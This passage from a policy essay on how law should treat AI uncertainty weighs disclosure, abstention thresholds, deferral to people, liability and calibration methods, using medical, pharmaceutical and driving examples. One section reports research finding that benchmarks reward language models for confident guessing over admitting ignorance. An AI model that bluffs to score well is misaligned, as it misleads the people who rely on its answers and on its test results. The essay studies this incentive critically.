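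These proposals measure different things: uncertainty and severity. Suppose a wrong answer about chest pain does 100 times as much harm as a wrong answer about a mild rash. If the chest pain answer has a 2% chance of being wrong and the rash answer has a 30% chance, the expected harm from the chest pain answer is still about seven times as large. A rule based only on uncertainty would flag the rash answer and might pass the chest pain answer. A rule based only on severity would put the same warning on every answer about chest pain, whether the chance of error was 2% or 40%.

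American policy on AI disclosure has mostly dealt with matters other than uncertainty. *AI Output Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, discusses telling people when they are dealing with AI, marking AI-generated content and recording incidents. It also notes that authenticated content isn't necessarily true. A label can correctly identify the chatbot that wrote a paragraph without helping the reader judge whether to believe it.

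## The case for requiring systems to abstain or defer

The main argument for a duty to abstain is that it stops errors before they reach anyone. A disclosure rule instead leaves the person least able to judge an answer to decide whether to trust it. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that a child's rash is harmless and adds that it is 60% confident. The parent knows the answer is doubtful but lacks the medical training to check it. If the chatbot had abstained and passed the question to a nurse, the parent would never have seen the doubtful answer.

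In the 1,000-case example, the user with confidence scores caught 40 errors, but only because she had time to check 100 answers and could recognise every mistake. A system that abstained on those 100 cases would avoid the same 40 errors without any effort from her, but it would also withhold 60 correct answers. If nobody else handles those cases, abstaining is worthwhile only when a wrong answer is more than 2.5 times as bad as no answer.

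### Medical systems that say "I don't know"

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue in *Second opinion needed* that medical AI should be able to ask for help with an unusual case, as doctors do when they ask a colleague. They also think uncertainty estimates should be a required part of bringing medical AI into clinics. Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

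Most models still can't, according to *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*. The hospital behind that paper built a model to grade the risk of rare tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, from CT scans. More than ten years of records gave it only a small dataset, and there was no more data to collect. The hospital's radiologists wanted to know how far they could trust a prediction for a new patient.

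Kompa and colleagues use two heart patients to illustrate when a system might abstain. They resampled a public dataset 1,000 times, trained a simple model on each version and compared the predictions. The estimated risk of heart disease was 55% for the first patient and 65% for the second, but the second estimate varied about twice as much from model to model, with a standard deviation of 15.3 percentage points against 7.6. Kompa and colleagues would flag the second patient for more tests because of this variation.

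A rule based only on the risk score would do the opposite. It would require abstention for the patient with a 55% risk before the patient with a 65% risk, because 55% is closer to a coin toss. A law requiring systems to abstain "when confidence is low" would therefore have to specify whether confidence means the score, its stability or both.

The abstention Kompa and colleagues have in mind is also fairly mild, because the system could still display its output, with "I don't know" as a signal that a person needs to look. That suits a cardiologist, who can weigh a doubtful estimate against everything else in the file. It suits the parent with the chatbot much less, since the parent would still see the doubtful answer, only with a warning attached. The burden argument supports withholding the output mainly where the reader can't check it.

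### When deferral reduces errors

Deferral prevents an error only if the person who takes the case gets it right. The system in the example would have been wrong on about 23% of the 300 cases below the 90% threshold, so deferring them reduces total errors only if the people who take them are wrong less often.

The best threshold also depends on how often people err. The table assumes that people err equally often on all deferred cases.

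| People's error rate on deferred cases | Total errors, no threshold | Total errors, 80% threshold (100 deferred) | Total errors, 90% threshold (300 deferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84 | 49 | **29** |
| 10% | 84 | 54 | **44** |
| 20% | 84 | **64** | 74 |
| 30% | 84 | **74** | 104 |

If people err 20% of the time, a 90% threshold still produces fewer errors than no threshold, but ten more than an 80% threshold. It defers 200 more cases than the 80% threshold does, and people get 40 of those wrong, where the system would have gotten 30 wrong. If people err 30% of the time, the 90% threshold produces more errors than no threshold.

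A trained professional could plausibly be wrong on 20% or 30% of deferred cases, because those cases aren't typical. A radiologist who is wrong on 5% of all exams could be wrong far more often on the ones where the image itself is ambiguous. The case for deferral is stronger when the system's uncertainty comes from having too few similar cases in its training data. Software trained on women over 50 may give an uncertain result for a 45-year-old woman whose exam is routine for the radiologist.

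To find out whether deferral works, one has to test the system and the person together. *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* describes such a test in sleep medicine. Algorithms labelled the stages of a night's sleep, and the researchers highlighted the uncertain stretches for a clinician to review, then measured the accuracy of the combined result. If a duty to abstain came without this kind of test, it could easily make matters worse without anyone noticing.

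### Tests that reward guessing

Developers often don't build abstention into their systems when no law requires it, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

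A model that always answers will almost inevitably make some of these errors, which it could avoid by saying "I don't know." Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a date once or never has little to go on. By the paper's estimate, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Developers compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine graded answers strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though "I don't know"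 could still score below a passable answer containing a falsehood.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model that is right with probability p, the average score from answering is

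p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher, so a model gains by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. With a 9-point penalty, a wrong answer scores 10 points less than a right one and an abstention scores 1 point less, which is equivalent to Chow's rule with an error treated as ten times as bad as an abstention.

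The system from the example shows how much the scoring matters.

| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score without a penalty | Score with a 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 916 | 84 | **916** | 160 |
| 80% | 856 | 44 | 856 | 460 |
| 90% | 686 | 14 | 686 | **560** |

Under ordinary scoring, the system that guesses every time looks best by a wide margin. A developer that made its model more cautious would fall in the rankings, even if its customers would be better off. As with disclosure, a legal duty on every competitor would remove that disadvantage.

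This is a good argument for change, but it doesn't show that the change must be a duty to abstain. Kalai and colleagues address the people who run benchmarks, not legislators. A regulator could follow their advice by requiring penalties for wrong answers in any test a provider uses to declare its accuracy. The paper's case also rests on this arithmetic and the review of ten benchmarks, not on an experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and got a more honest model.

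### Four ways to write the duty

A legislature can require abstention in at least four ways, which differ mainly in who decides how bad an error is.

| Form of the duty | Possible wording | Who weighs the errors |
|---|---|---|
| One number in law | Abstain below 90% confidence | The legislature, once for every use |
| A number for each use | Do not clear a mammogram below 99% confidence | A regulator, use by use |
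| A justified threshold | Set a suitable threshold and document the reasons | The provider |
| A fallback duty | Hand over when conditions leave the tested range | Mostly the provider, in choosing what range to test |

A single confidence threshold for all uses would be simple to write but hard to defend, because the right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. When an error is only twice as bad, as it might be for software that sorts customer emails, a 90% threshold nearly doubles the total loss across the 1,000 cases. If an error were 100 times as bad, the same threshold would be too lax. The system would still answer 700 cases at 98% confidence, for a total loss of 1,700, while referring every case would result in a loss of 1,000.

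Kalai and colleagues accept thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random", but only for testing whether a model can adjust to any threshold it is given. A law needs a threshold that suits the actual harm, yet Kalai and colleagues judged it impractical to base penalties on real-world harm, because that harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

That objection is weaker when a regulator deals with one narrow use at a time. EU law sets a confidence level for the prudent valuation of banks' assets, although an uncertain bank lowers its valuation instead of withholding it. A regulator could similarly set confidence levels for mammogram software, one for clearing an exam and another for recalling a woman. The best levels would still vary between hospitals, because they depend on how often the local radiologists are wrong about the deferred exams.

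A regulator could also cap the error rate among the answers a system gives, and the cap would determine the threshold. Kompa and colleagues note that researchers can convert a rule based on costs into one based on a performance target, or the reverse. In the example, a 5% cap would allow the 80% threshold, which gives 4.9% errors, while a 2% cap would require the 90% threshold. The threshold that meets the cap would change if the system moved to a clinic with harder cases, so somebody would have to recheck it there.

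### A draft rule for drug factories

The third form, a threshold that the provider has to justify, already exists in a draft. *Annex 22* from PIC/S, a co-operation scheme for national medicines inspectors, would add AI to the European guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines. It covers models in critical uses, such as software that accepts or rejects products on a production line. These models "should have an appropriate threshold setting", and if a confidence score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model label the outcome "undecided". During testing, the system should log the confidence score for every prediction where applicable.

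Annex 22 comes closer to a compulsory abstention threshold than the AI Act or the rules for the retinopathy device, but none of them sets one. In Annex 22, a threshold is an expectation, with no number given, and the "undecided" label is only something to consider.

Another clause limits the manufacturer's freedom by requiring a model's pass marks to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. Suppose human inspectors classify 94% of items correctly. The system from the example would fail if it classified everything, because it would get only 91.6% right. With the threshold at 90%, it gets 98% right on the items it answers. The clause could therefore push manufacturers towards abstention if "undecided" items don't count against the model, but the draft doesn't specify how to count them.

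The draft excludes generative AI from all critical uses, a blunt way to handle systems whose uncertainty is hard to measure. The European Medicines Agency is reconsidering that exclusion. Responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing such models, and the EMA held a workshop on this in June and July 2026. The draft drew about 1,300 comments and was still not final in early November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

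In his column, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a failure that a threshold might well have missed. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of production incidents, and staff approved each rating. The tool always rated one site's incidents low or medium. It had learned from a factory that made sterile products, so it looked for words such as "sterile" and rated incidents as minor when it didn't find them. This site did packaging, and some of its incidents should have been rated high. Each rating looked plausible by itself, and the company saw the pattern only when it compared several months of results.

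Nothing in the story suggests that the tool would have reported low confidence. A simpler rule would have worked, because the company knew which sites the training data came from. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

### Falling back outside the tested range

Rules for automated driving require systems to abstain or defer. A car's automated system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for, such as motorways in dry weather. When the car is about to leave those conditions, the system has to hand over control or bring the car to a safe stop.

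In June 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted two parallel sets of requirements for automated driving. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that some systems depend on a "fallback user", a person in the car who must take over when asked, while others work without one. A system that depends on a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

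One of the two sets, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

A fallback duty is easier to check than a confidence threshold, since an inspector can establish whether it was raining or whether the car had left the motorway without trusting a score the system produced. In breast screening, a similar rule would send the 45-year-old's exam to radiologists because of her age alone. But like a warning in the manual, it would not help the 60-year-old with the hidden tumour, whose case would also require a confidence threshold.

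The driving rules also show that the safety of abstaining depends on what the system does next. The UN requirements specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of draft guidance. The car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, which could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. Stopping in a live lane is the most dangerous of these options, so a duty to "fall back" that allowed it too freely would replace one risk with another.

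Some details are still in dispute. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road safety group proposed a clearer rule for failed handovers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the person isn't properly engaged by the end of the transition time, the system would have to stop the handover and bring the car to a safe state. A British paper from the same round of talks lists open questions about what should happen after a car leaves its operating conditions.

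The regulations also leave a lot to manufacturers. They rely more on safety management, monitoring and a "safety case" (the manufacturer's own argument that the vehicle is safe) than on strict pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and UN News (2026) reports that their safety management systems must be audited. So in practice, the fallback duty overlaps with the duty to justify a threshold.

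The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's (2022) distinction between "attainable" and "expected" safe states would help keep a fallback duty from becoming too weak. The attainable state is the best one the car can reach given the limits of its automated system. The expected state is the one it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of those limits. If the shoulder is empty but the software can only brake in a straight line, stopping in the lane meets the attainable standard but not the expected one, so only the expected standard gives the manufacturer a reason to build better software.

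The same choice would arise with other kinds of AI. Suppose mammogram software isn't connected to the radiologists' worklist and can only show an error message when it abstains. That message would satisfy an attainable standard, but an expected standard would require the provider to connect the software to the worklist so that the exam reached a radiologist.

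## The case for regulating results instead

Duties to disclose or abstain prescribe how a provider deals with uncertainty. The law could instead regulate the results for people, either by setting a level of performance that a system must reach or by making firms pay for the harm their errors cause. The provider would then choose between confidence scores, abstention and a better model.

Suppose each wrong answer from the system that gets 84 of 1,000 wrong does $100 of harm, which the provider must pay for, and each abstention loses the provider $10 of business. An error then costs ten times as much as an abstention, so by Chow's rule the provider would choose the 90% threshold without a law requiring it, at a total cost of $4,400. But if spending $1,000 on a better model would let it answer all 1,000 cases with 30 errors, the provider would do that instead, because the total cost would be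 only $4,000. A compulsory 90% threshold might prevent the provider from answering every case, since some of the better model's answers would probably still score below 90%.

A performance standard leaves providers the same freedom. A provider could meet a 5% cap on wrong answers with either the 80% threshold or the better model. The regulator would also have to require the system to answer a minimum share of cases, say 85%, or a provider could meet the cap by refusing every hard case.

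American banking regulators moved partway toward regulating results in 2026, when SR 26-2 dropped most of the earlier advice on uncertainty but still allowed supervisors to act against unsafe practices.

### Doubts about disclosure

Much of the support for regulating results comes from people who think disclosure rules don't work. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues assess disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways to regulate AI in the United States. One of their main worries is "regulatory mismatch", where complying with a rule does little to reduce the harm it was meant to address. For example, many companies check hiring software against a guideline that a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the majority's. A common way to pass is to discard data that correlate with race or sex. If those data also best predicted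 job performance, the software becomes less accurate and arguably no fairer.

Guha and colleagues class a confidence score as a "prediction-level" disclosure, meaning one about a single output. They warn that requiring disclosures at this level could be too expensive for systems that make millions of predictions a day. But their examples are explaining each prediction and estimating the value of each piece of training data, and a confidence score can cost far less than either.

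Their concern about regulators' capacity is more serious. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of the AI they used. At best, half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published one, and Customs and Border Protection refused to class its facial scanning as AI. Similarly, the US government's auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry. Checking whether a medical chatbot's scores are calibrated would be much harder than checking a list or a label.

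But performance standards need checking too, and Guha and colleagues found no federal agency well placed to audit AI. They also accept that information about certainty can help when someone has to make a decision, such as a doctor choosing between following a diagnostic program and ordering more tests. Their argument is stronger against vague or unverified disclosure than against confidence scores.

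The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider go much further. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Their evidence in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) comes from loans, medical consent, online contracts and other fields. In one study, roughly one person in 1,000 scrolled through a website's terms before agreeing, and those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged over 2,000 words. A software company promised $1,000 in its licence agreement to a user who responded, and nobody did until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

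More thorough disclosure didn't help much either. In another study, researchers wrote to patients about how their health plans paid doctors, then phoned them, repeated the information and quizzed them on it. Most still couldn't answer more than half of the questions.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think failure is built into mandatory disclosure because so many steps have to go right. Suppose a provider gives a sound warning 90% of the time, half of users notice it, half of those understand it, and half of those act sensibly on it. The warning then works about 11% of the time.

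Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to standard, pre-packaged disclosure, though they accept that information sometimes helps people decide. A general notice is exactly that kind of disclosure, but a confidence score fits the description less well because it varies from answer to answer and appears just when the user is deciding whether to rely on one. They also decline to name a replacement. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they advise policymakers to work out which problems need a real regulatory response and what would actually help. That advice is sensible, but advocates of liability and performance standards still have to prove their own case.

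### The FTC's proposal on truthful AI

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. These are claims, omissions or conduct likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decisions about a product. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, proposed a policy statement on how the ban applies to AI.

The FTC argues that people expect AI systems to aim for accuracy because companies have marketed them that way. A company that steers its system towards another goal without telling users is therefore likely to be deceiving them. The FTC cites one developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further fact-checking over 90% of the time, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*. The company's motive doesn't matter, so a company could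 break federal law by altering outputs to comply with a state anti-discrimination law. The FTC's announcement (2026) used Colorado's AI Act as its example. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* notes that Colorado had already repealed and replaced that law. The FTC objects to the replacement as well.

The proposal does little about ordinary mistakes. According to Steptoe, the FTC doesn't suggest that hallucinations, or made-up answers, are violations by themselves. If a chatbot wrongly tells a parent that a rash is harmless, the provider hasn't deceived anyone under this theory as long as it was trying to make the chatbot accurate. The theory might cover a provider that deliberately trained a chatbot to sound certain because users preferred that, but the FTC is mainly concerned with ideology.

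A company can also protect itself by clearly disclosing that its system puts other goals first. The FTC thinks boilerplate is unlikely to be enough, but gives little guidance on what would be.

Critics object to the government judging what is true. Zweifel-Keegan asks whether "accuracy" means matching the training data, which may be skewed, or matching the world. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), published by the digital rights group EFF, argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. TechFreedom (2026) complains that the FTC hasn't explained how the First Amendment lets it use its deception powers beyond advertising, where it has traditionally used them. These objections are strong against policing a chatbot's answers on history or politics, but much weaker when a company advertises 95% accuracy and delivers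 80%, because that is an ordinary false claim about a product.

Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

### Two chatbot errors in court

People harmed by an AI system's error can sometimes sue under laws much older than AI. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at that fare.

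In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The adjudicator called this argument "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

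The tribunal could rule against Air Canada without anyone measuring the chatbot's uncertainty. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. It could prevent the same mistake by correcting the chatbot, having it decline to answer refund questions, or taking it down.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, had less success against OpenAI. Goldman (2025) recounts his case in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely answered that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

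She gave three separate reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl knew ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

The warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of fault, because the judge counted them among its efforts to prevent harm. Walters argued that releasing a product bound to hallucinate was negligent in itself. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake no matter how careful it was, which is strict liability, not negligence. Strict liability is the purest form of regulating results, but a legislature would probably have to enact it.

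The two decisions are easy to reconcile because Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, while Riehl didn't believe the one he used and Walters lost nothing. The Canadian decision mentions no warning that the chatbot might be wrong, so it doesn't settle what effect one would have had. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but failed to produce them, so a company that produced its terms might do better.

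### When a compulsory warning becomes a shield

If a warning can defeat a lawsuit, a law that requires every provider to display one may give every provider a defence. Goldman notes that if disclaimers rule out defamation, suits of this kind are pointless. This is especially awkward in defamation, because the person who sees the warning isn't the person whose reputation is at stake. OpenAI warned Riehl, but the false accusation was about Walters.

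New York's vetoed bill shows how this could happen. It would have required a general notice but did not address liability for wrong answers. A provider could have added a line of text and then pointed to it in court. Something similar happened with cigarettes. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that the federal law on cigarette warnings blocked some claims that tobacco companies should have warned smokers better.

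In *Walters*, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, as well as seeing a notice, so the case doesn't establish that a notice is always enough. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more. A legislature could settle the question now by stating in any disclosure law that displaying the required warning is no defence to a claim for harm.

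A confidence score would favor the provider less than a general notice would. In the 1,000-case example, a general notice would cover all 84 errors if a court treated it as fair warning. But 14 of those errors carry a score of 98%. If the court treated any score below 90% as fair warning, the provider could still be liable for those 14. The 98% score would even help the person suing, because it indicated that the answer was almost certainly right.

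### Errors that nobody sues over

Liability gives firms the right incentive only if they pay for most of the harm they cause. If nine out of ten people harmed by the system never find out or never sue, the provider pays for much less harm than it causes.

| Provider's choice | Harm to users | Provider's cost if it pays for every error | Provider's cost if it pays for one error in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
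| Answer everything | $8,400 | $8,400 | **$840** |
| Abstain below 80% | $4,400 | $5,400 | $1,440 |
| Abstain below 90% | $1,400 | $4,400 | $3,140 |
| Buy the better model | $3,000 | **$4,000** | $1,300 |

The provider's cheapest choice is now the most harmful one. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by ten, but to choose that multiplier they would need to know how many errors went undiscovered.

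Those who do find out may be unable to prove the cause. Moffatt had to show only that the claims were "more likely than not" true, which was easy with a screenshot. The 52-year-old woman in the Dutch mammogram study would have had a harder time. If a clinic had let the system clear her exam, no radiologist would have read it, and nobody could be sure that one would have caught the cancer. If radiologists would catch 45 of 100 such cancers, no individual patient could show that a radiologist would probably have caught hers, so the provider might pay nothing for 45 delayed diagnoses.

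The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, should make it easier for victims to prove their claims. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it, provided the victim shows that it is likely. But the victim still has to discover the harm first.

### A duty to tell the truth

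Other harms are spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If a chatbot slightly misstates the causes of a war to a million students, none of them has a claim worth bringing. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call such output "careless speech". It includes subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone. They consider it more dangerous than obvious hallucinations because it could gradually degrade science, education and shared knowledge.

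*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* finds only a few duties to tell the truth in EU law, mostly vague or limited to particular professions and sectors. It proposes a new duty for providers of general-purpose language models, and of commercial products based on them, to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes and draw on a representative range of sources. The most promising precedent the paper identifies is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

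The proposal is partly a response to how companies use disclaimers. Microsoft marketed its Bing chatbot as similar to a research assistant, but warned in a notice that the chatbot's answers might sound convincing and still be wrong. In the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), Wachter says current incentives favour reducing companies' liability over making the technology more truthful.

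As with the FTC's statement, somebody has to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that completely fixing these errors before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, and they doubt one is possible. The duty looks more workable for narrow products. A regulator could test a drug-dosage tool against standard references and set a maximum error rate without waiting for a victim to come forward, but it couldn't do the same for every conversation about politics.

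### Monitoring medical AI after it goes on sale

A regulator can also check directly for harm. In *The Regulation of Uncertainty*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, Coleman and Pencina (2025) argue that the FDA should put more weight on how medical AI performs after it reaches the market. They say that some AI systems behave unpredictably, that others change with new data, and that overly strict rules could keep life-saving products from patients. The FDA raised the same trade-off in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI.

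The agency can already order manufacturers to study a device after launch, but it started fewer than ten such studies a year in the decade before the paper. It has also suggested that it lacks the staff to monitor all AI devices. Coleman and Pencina therefore propose that hospitals and developers share standardised data on patient outcomes.

Pooling results across clinics makes a drop in performance much easier to detect. Suppose an update causes mammogram software to catch 80% of cancers instead of 87%. A clinic that sees ten cancers a year would expect two misses instead of 1.3, and couldn't tell that anything had changed. A hundred such clinics together would expect 200 misses instead of 130, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

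But hospitals would have to want to take part. Coleman and Pencina expect them to join partly to reduce their own liability, an incentive that weakens if a warning already protects them. Clinics would also have to track the cancers they missed, and pooled data won't include those if clinics follow up only the women they recall. To judge mammogram software by its results, a regulator would have to require follow-up of the women the software clears, for instance by matching screening records with a cancer registry, and this might take years.

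## Whether uncertainty can be measured well enough for a legal threshold

A legal threshold of 90% works only if outputs scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. A provider can get close to this with a classifier (a system that picks from a fixed list of categories), and an inspector can check it, as long as new cases resemble the test cases. Providers and inspectors can do much less with a chatbot that answers any question at any length.

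### How a classifier gets its scores

A neural network that sorts moles into "harmless" and "melanoma" first computes a raw number z for each category. A formula called the softmax then turns these numbers into shares that add up to 100%. The share for category i is

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is normally 1. If the raw numbers are 4 for harmless and 1 for melanoma, the network gives "harmless" 95%. That looks like a confidence score, but nothing in the formula makes it match how often the network is right.

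The easiest repair is recalibration. The provider runs the network on labelled cases that weren't used to train it, compares the scores with the results and adjusts the scores to match. The best-known version, temperature scaling, changes only T. If T = 2 fits the new cases best, the 95% becomes 82%. With two categories, temperature scaling changes the size of the scores but not their order, so it can't improve a system's ranking of which answers are most likely to be wrong.

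Ensembles provide information that a single network's output lacks. In the version Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova describe, the system averages the outputs of several copies and uses the variance between them to measure uncertainty. This can show, for example, that risk estimates varied more from model to model for one of the two heart patients than for the other.

Training an ensemble of five copies of a model takes a lot of computation. Rabanser gets a similar uncertainty signal from one training run by saving the network at intervals and measuring how much the saved versions disagree. Using a single run would also ease the worry that estimating uncertainty could push a model over the AI Act's computation threshold.

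### Calibration error

The usual way to check confidence scores is to sort test cases into bands of similar confidence and find the gap in each band between the average score and the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band. For example, the overconfident version of the 1,000-case system scores its 200 middling cases at 95% but gets only 85% of them right. If those cases form one band, the 10-point gap adds 2 percentage points to the system's expected calibration error, because the band holds a fifth of the cases.

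| Confidence score | Cases | Share right | Gap | Contribution to calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 700 | 98% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 95% | 200 | 85% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |

The overall calibration error is only 2 points, but all of it comes from cases that wrongly clear a 90% threshold, and those cases raise the number of wrong answers from 14 to 44. A regulator using a threshold should test calibration near that threshold as well as overall.

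The result also depends on how wide the bands are, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues note in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Suppose a system reports 91% confidence on 400 cases and gets 96% of them right, and reports 95% confidence on 200 cases and gets 85% right. If both groups fall into one band from 90% to 100%, the gaps cancel and the calibration error is zero. With a separate band for each group, the error is 6.7 percentage points. A rule that caps calibration error without fixing the bands lets the provider choose them.

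Narrower bands don't reveal every problem. A system might give 1,000 mammograms the same 90% confidence score, with 800 from familiar scanners and 200 from a new one. If it is right on 94% of the first group and 74% of the second, it is right on exactly 900 exams and looks perfectly calibrated. Only splitting the results by scanner shows that the score overstates accuracy on the new one by 16 percentage points.

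### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to get a guarantee without trusting the scores. It turns them into a list of possible answers that contains the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. For a mole classifier with three categories (harmless, melanoma and other cancer), it works like this:

1. The provider sets aside 99 moles with known diagnoses that the classifier has never seen.
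2. For each mole, it calculates a miss: 100% minus the score the classifier gave the true category.
3. It sorts the 99 misses from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Say this is 70%.
4. For a new mole, the system lists every category with a miss of 70% or less, meaning a score of at least 30%.

If a new mole scores 62% for harmless, 35% for melanoma and 3% for other cancer, the list is "harmless or melanoma".

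The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new mole comes from the same source as the other 99, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, in which case the true category is on the list. This holds even if the classifier is bad, but the lists will then be long.

This is attractive to a regulator, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to the average across all cases. If one mole in 100 is a melanoma, a system that always lists only "harmless" satisfies a 90% guarantee and misses every melanoma. The provider can fix this by running the procedure separately on melanomas, but a 99% guarantee for them requires at least 99 diagnosed melanomas. The same applies to each age group or skin tone. Nobody can give such a guarantee for an individual patient, because there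 aren't 99 earlier patients exactly like her.

The guarantee also does not carry over to abstention. Suppose a system abstains whenever its list has more than one entry. Out of 1,000 cases, it might produce 400 lists with multiple entries, all containing the truth, and 600 single answers, 100 of which are wrong. Across all 1,000 cases, the list contains the truth 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but only 83% of the answers people receive are right.

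The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 moles the provider might have picked. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between 84% and 95%. With 999 moles, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

### When the data change

If a clinic buys a new camera, its images no longer come from the same source as those of the 99 moles, so the rank argument fails. Recalibration has the same weakness because it fits the scores to old cases.

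*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, is the standard test of whether calibration holds up when the data changes. They trained classifiers on ordinary data and then tested them on increasingly distorted versions, such as blurred or noisy photographs. As the distortion increased, accuracy fell and calibration got worse, because the classifiers' confidence scores didn't fall as fast as their accuracy. Temperature scaling worked well on the original data but much less well on distorted data. Ensembles generally held up best, and about five models were enough to get most of the benefit.

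Minderer and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that newer image classifiers were better calibrated than older ones and lost less of their calibration on changed data. But a provider can't tell from this finding how its own product will behave on next year's scanner. The provider should therefore describe the patients and equipment behind any calibration result, and repeat the test when either changes.

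### Asking a language model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different kind of model, objects that the score is only more generated text. The model has learned from its training text how sure people tend to sound, but not how often their confidence is justified.

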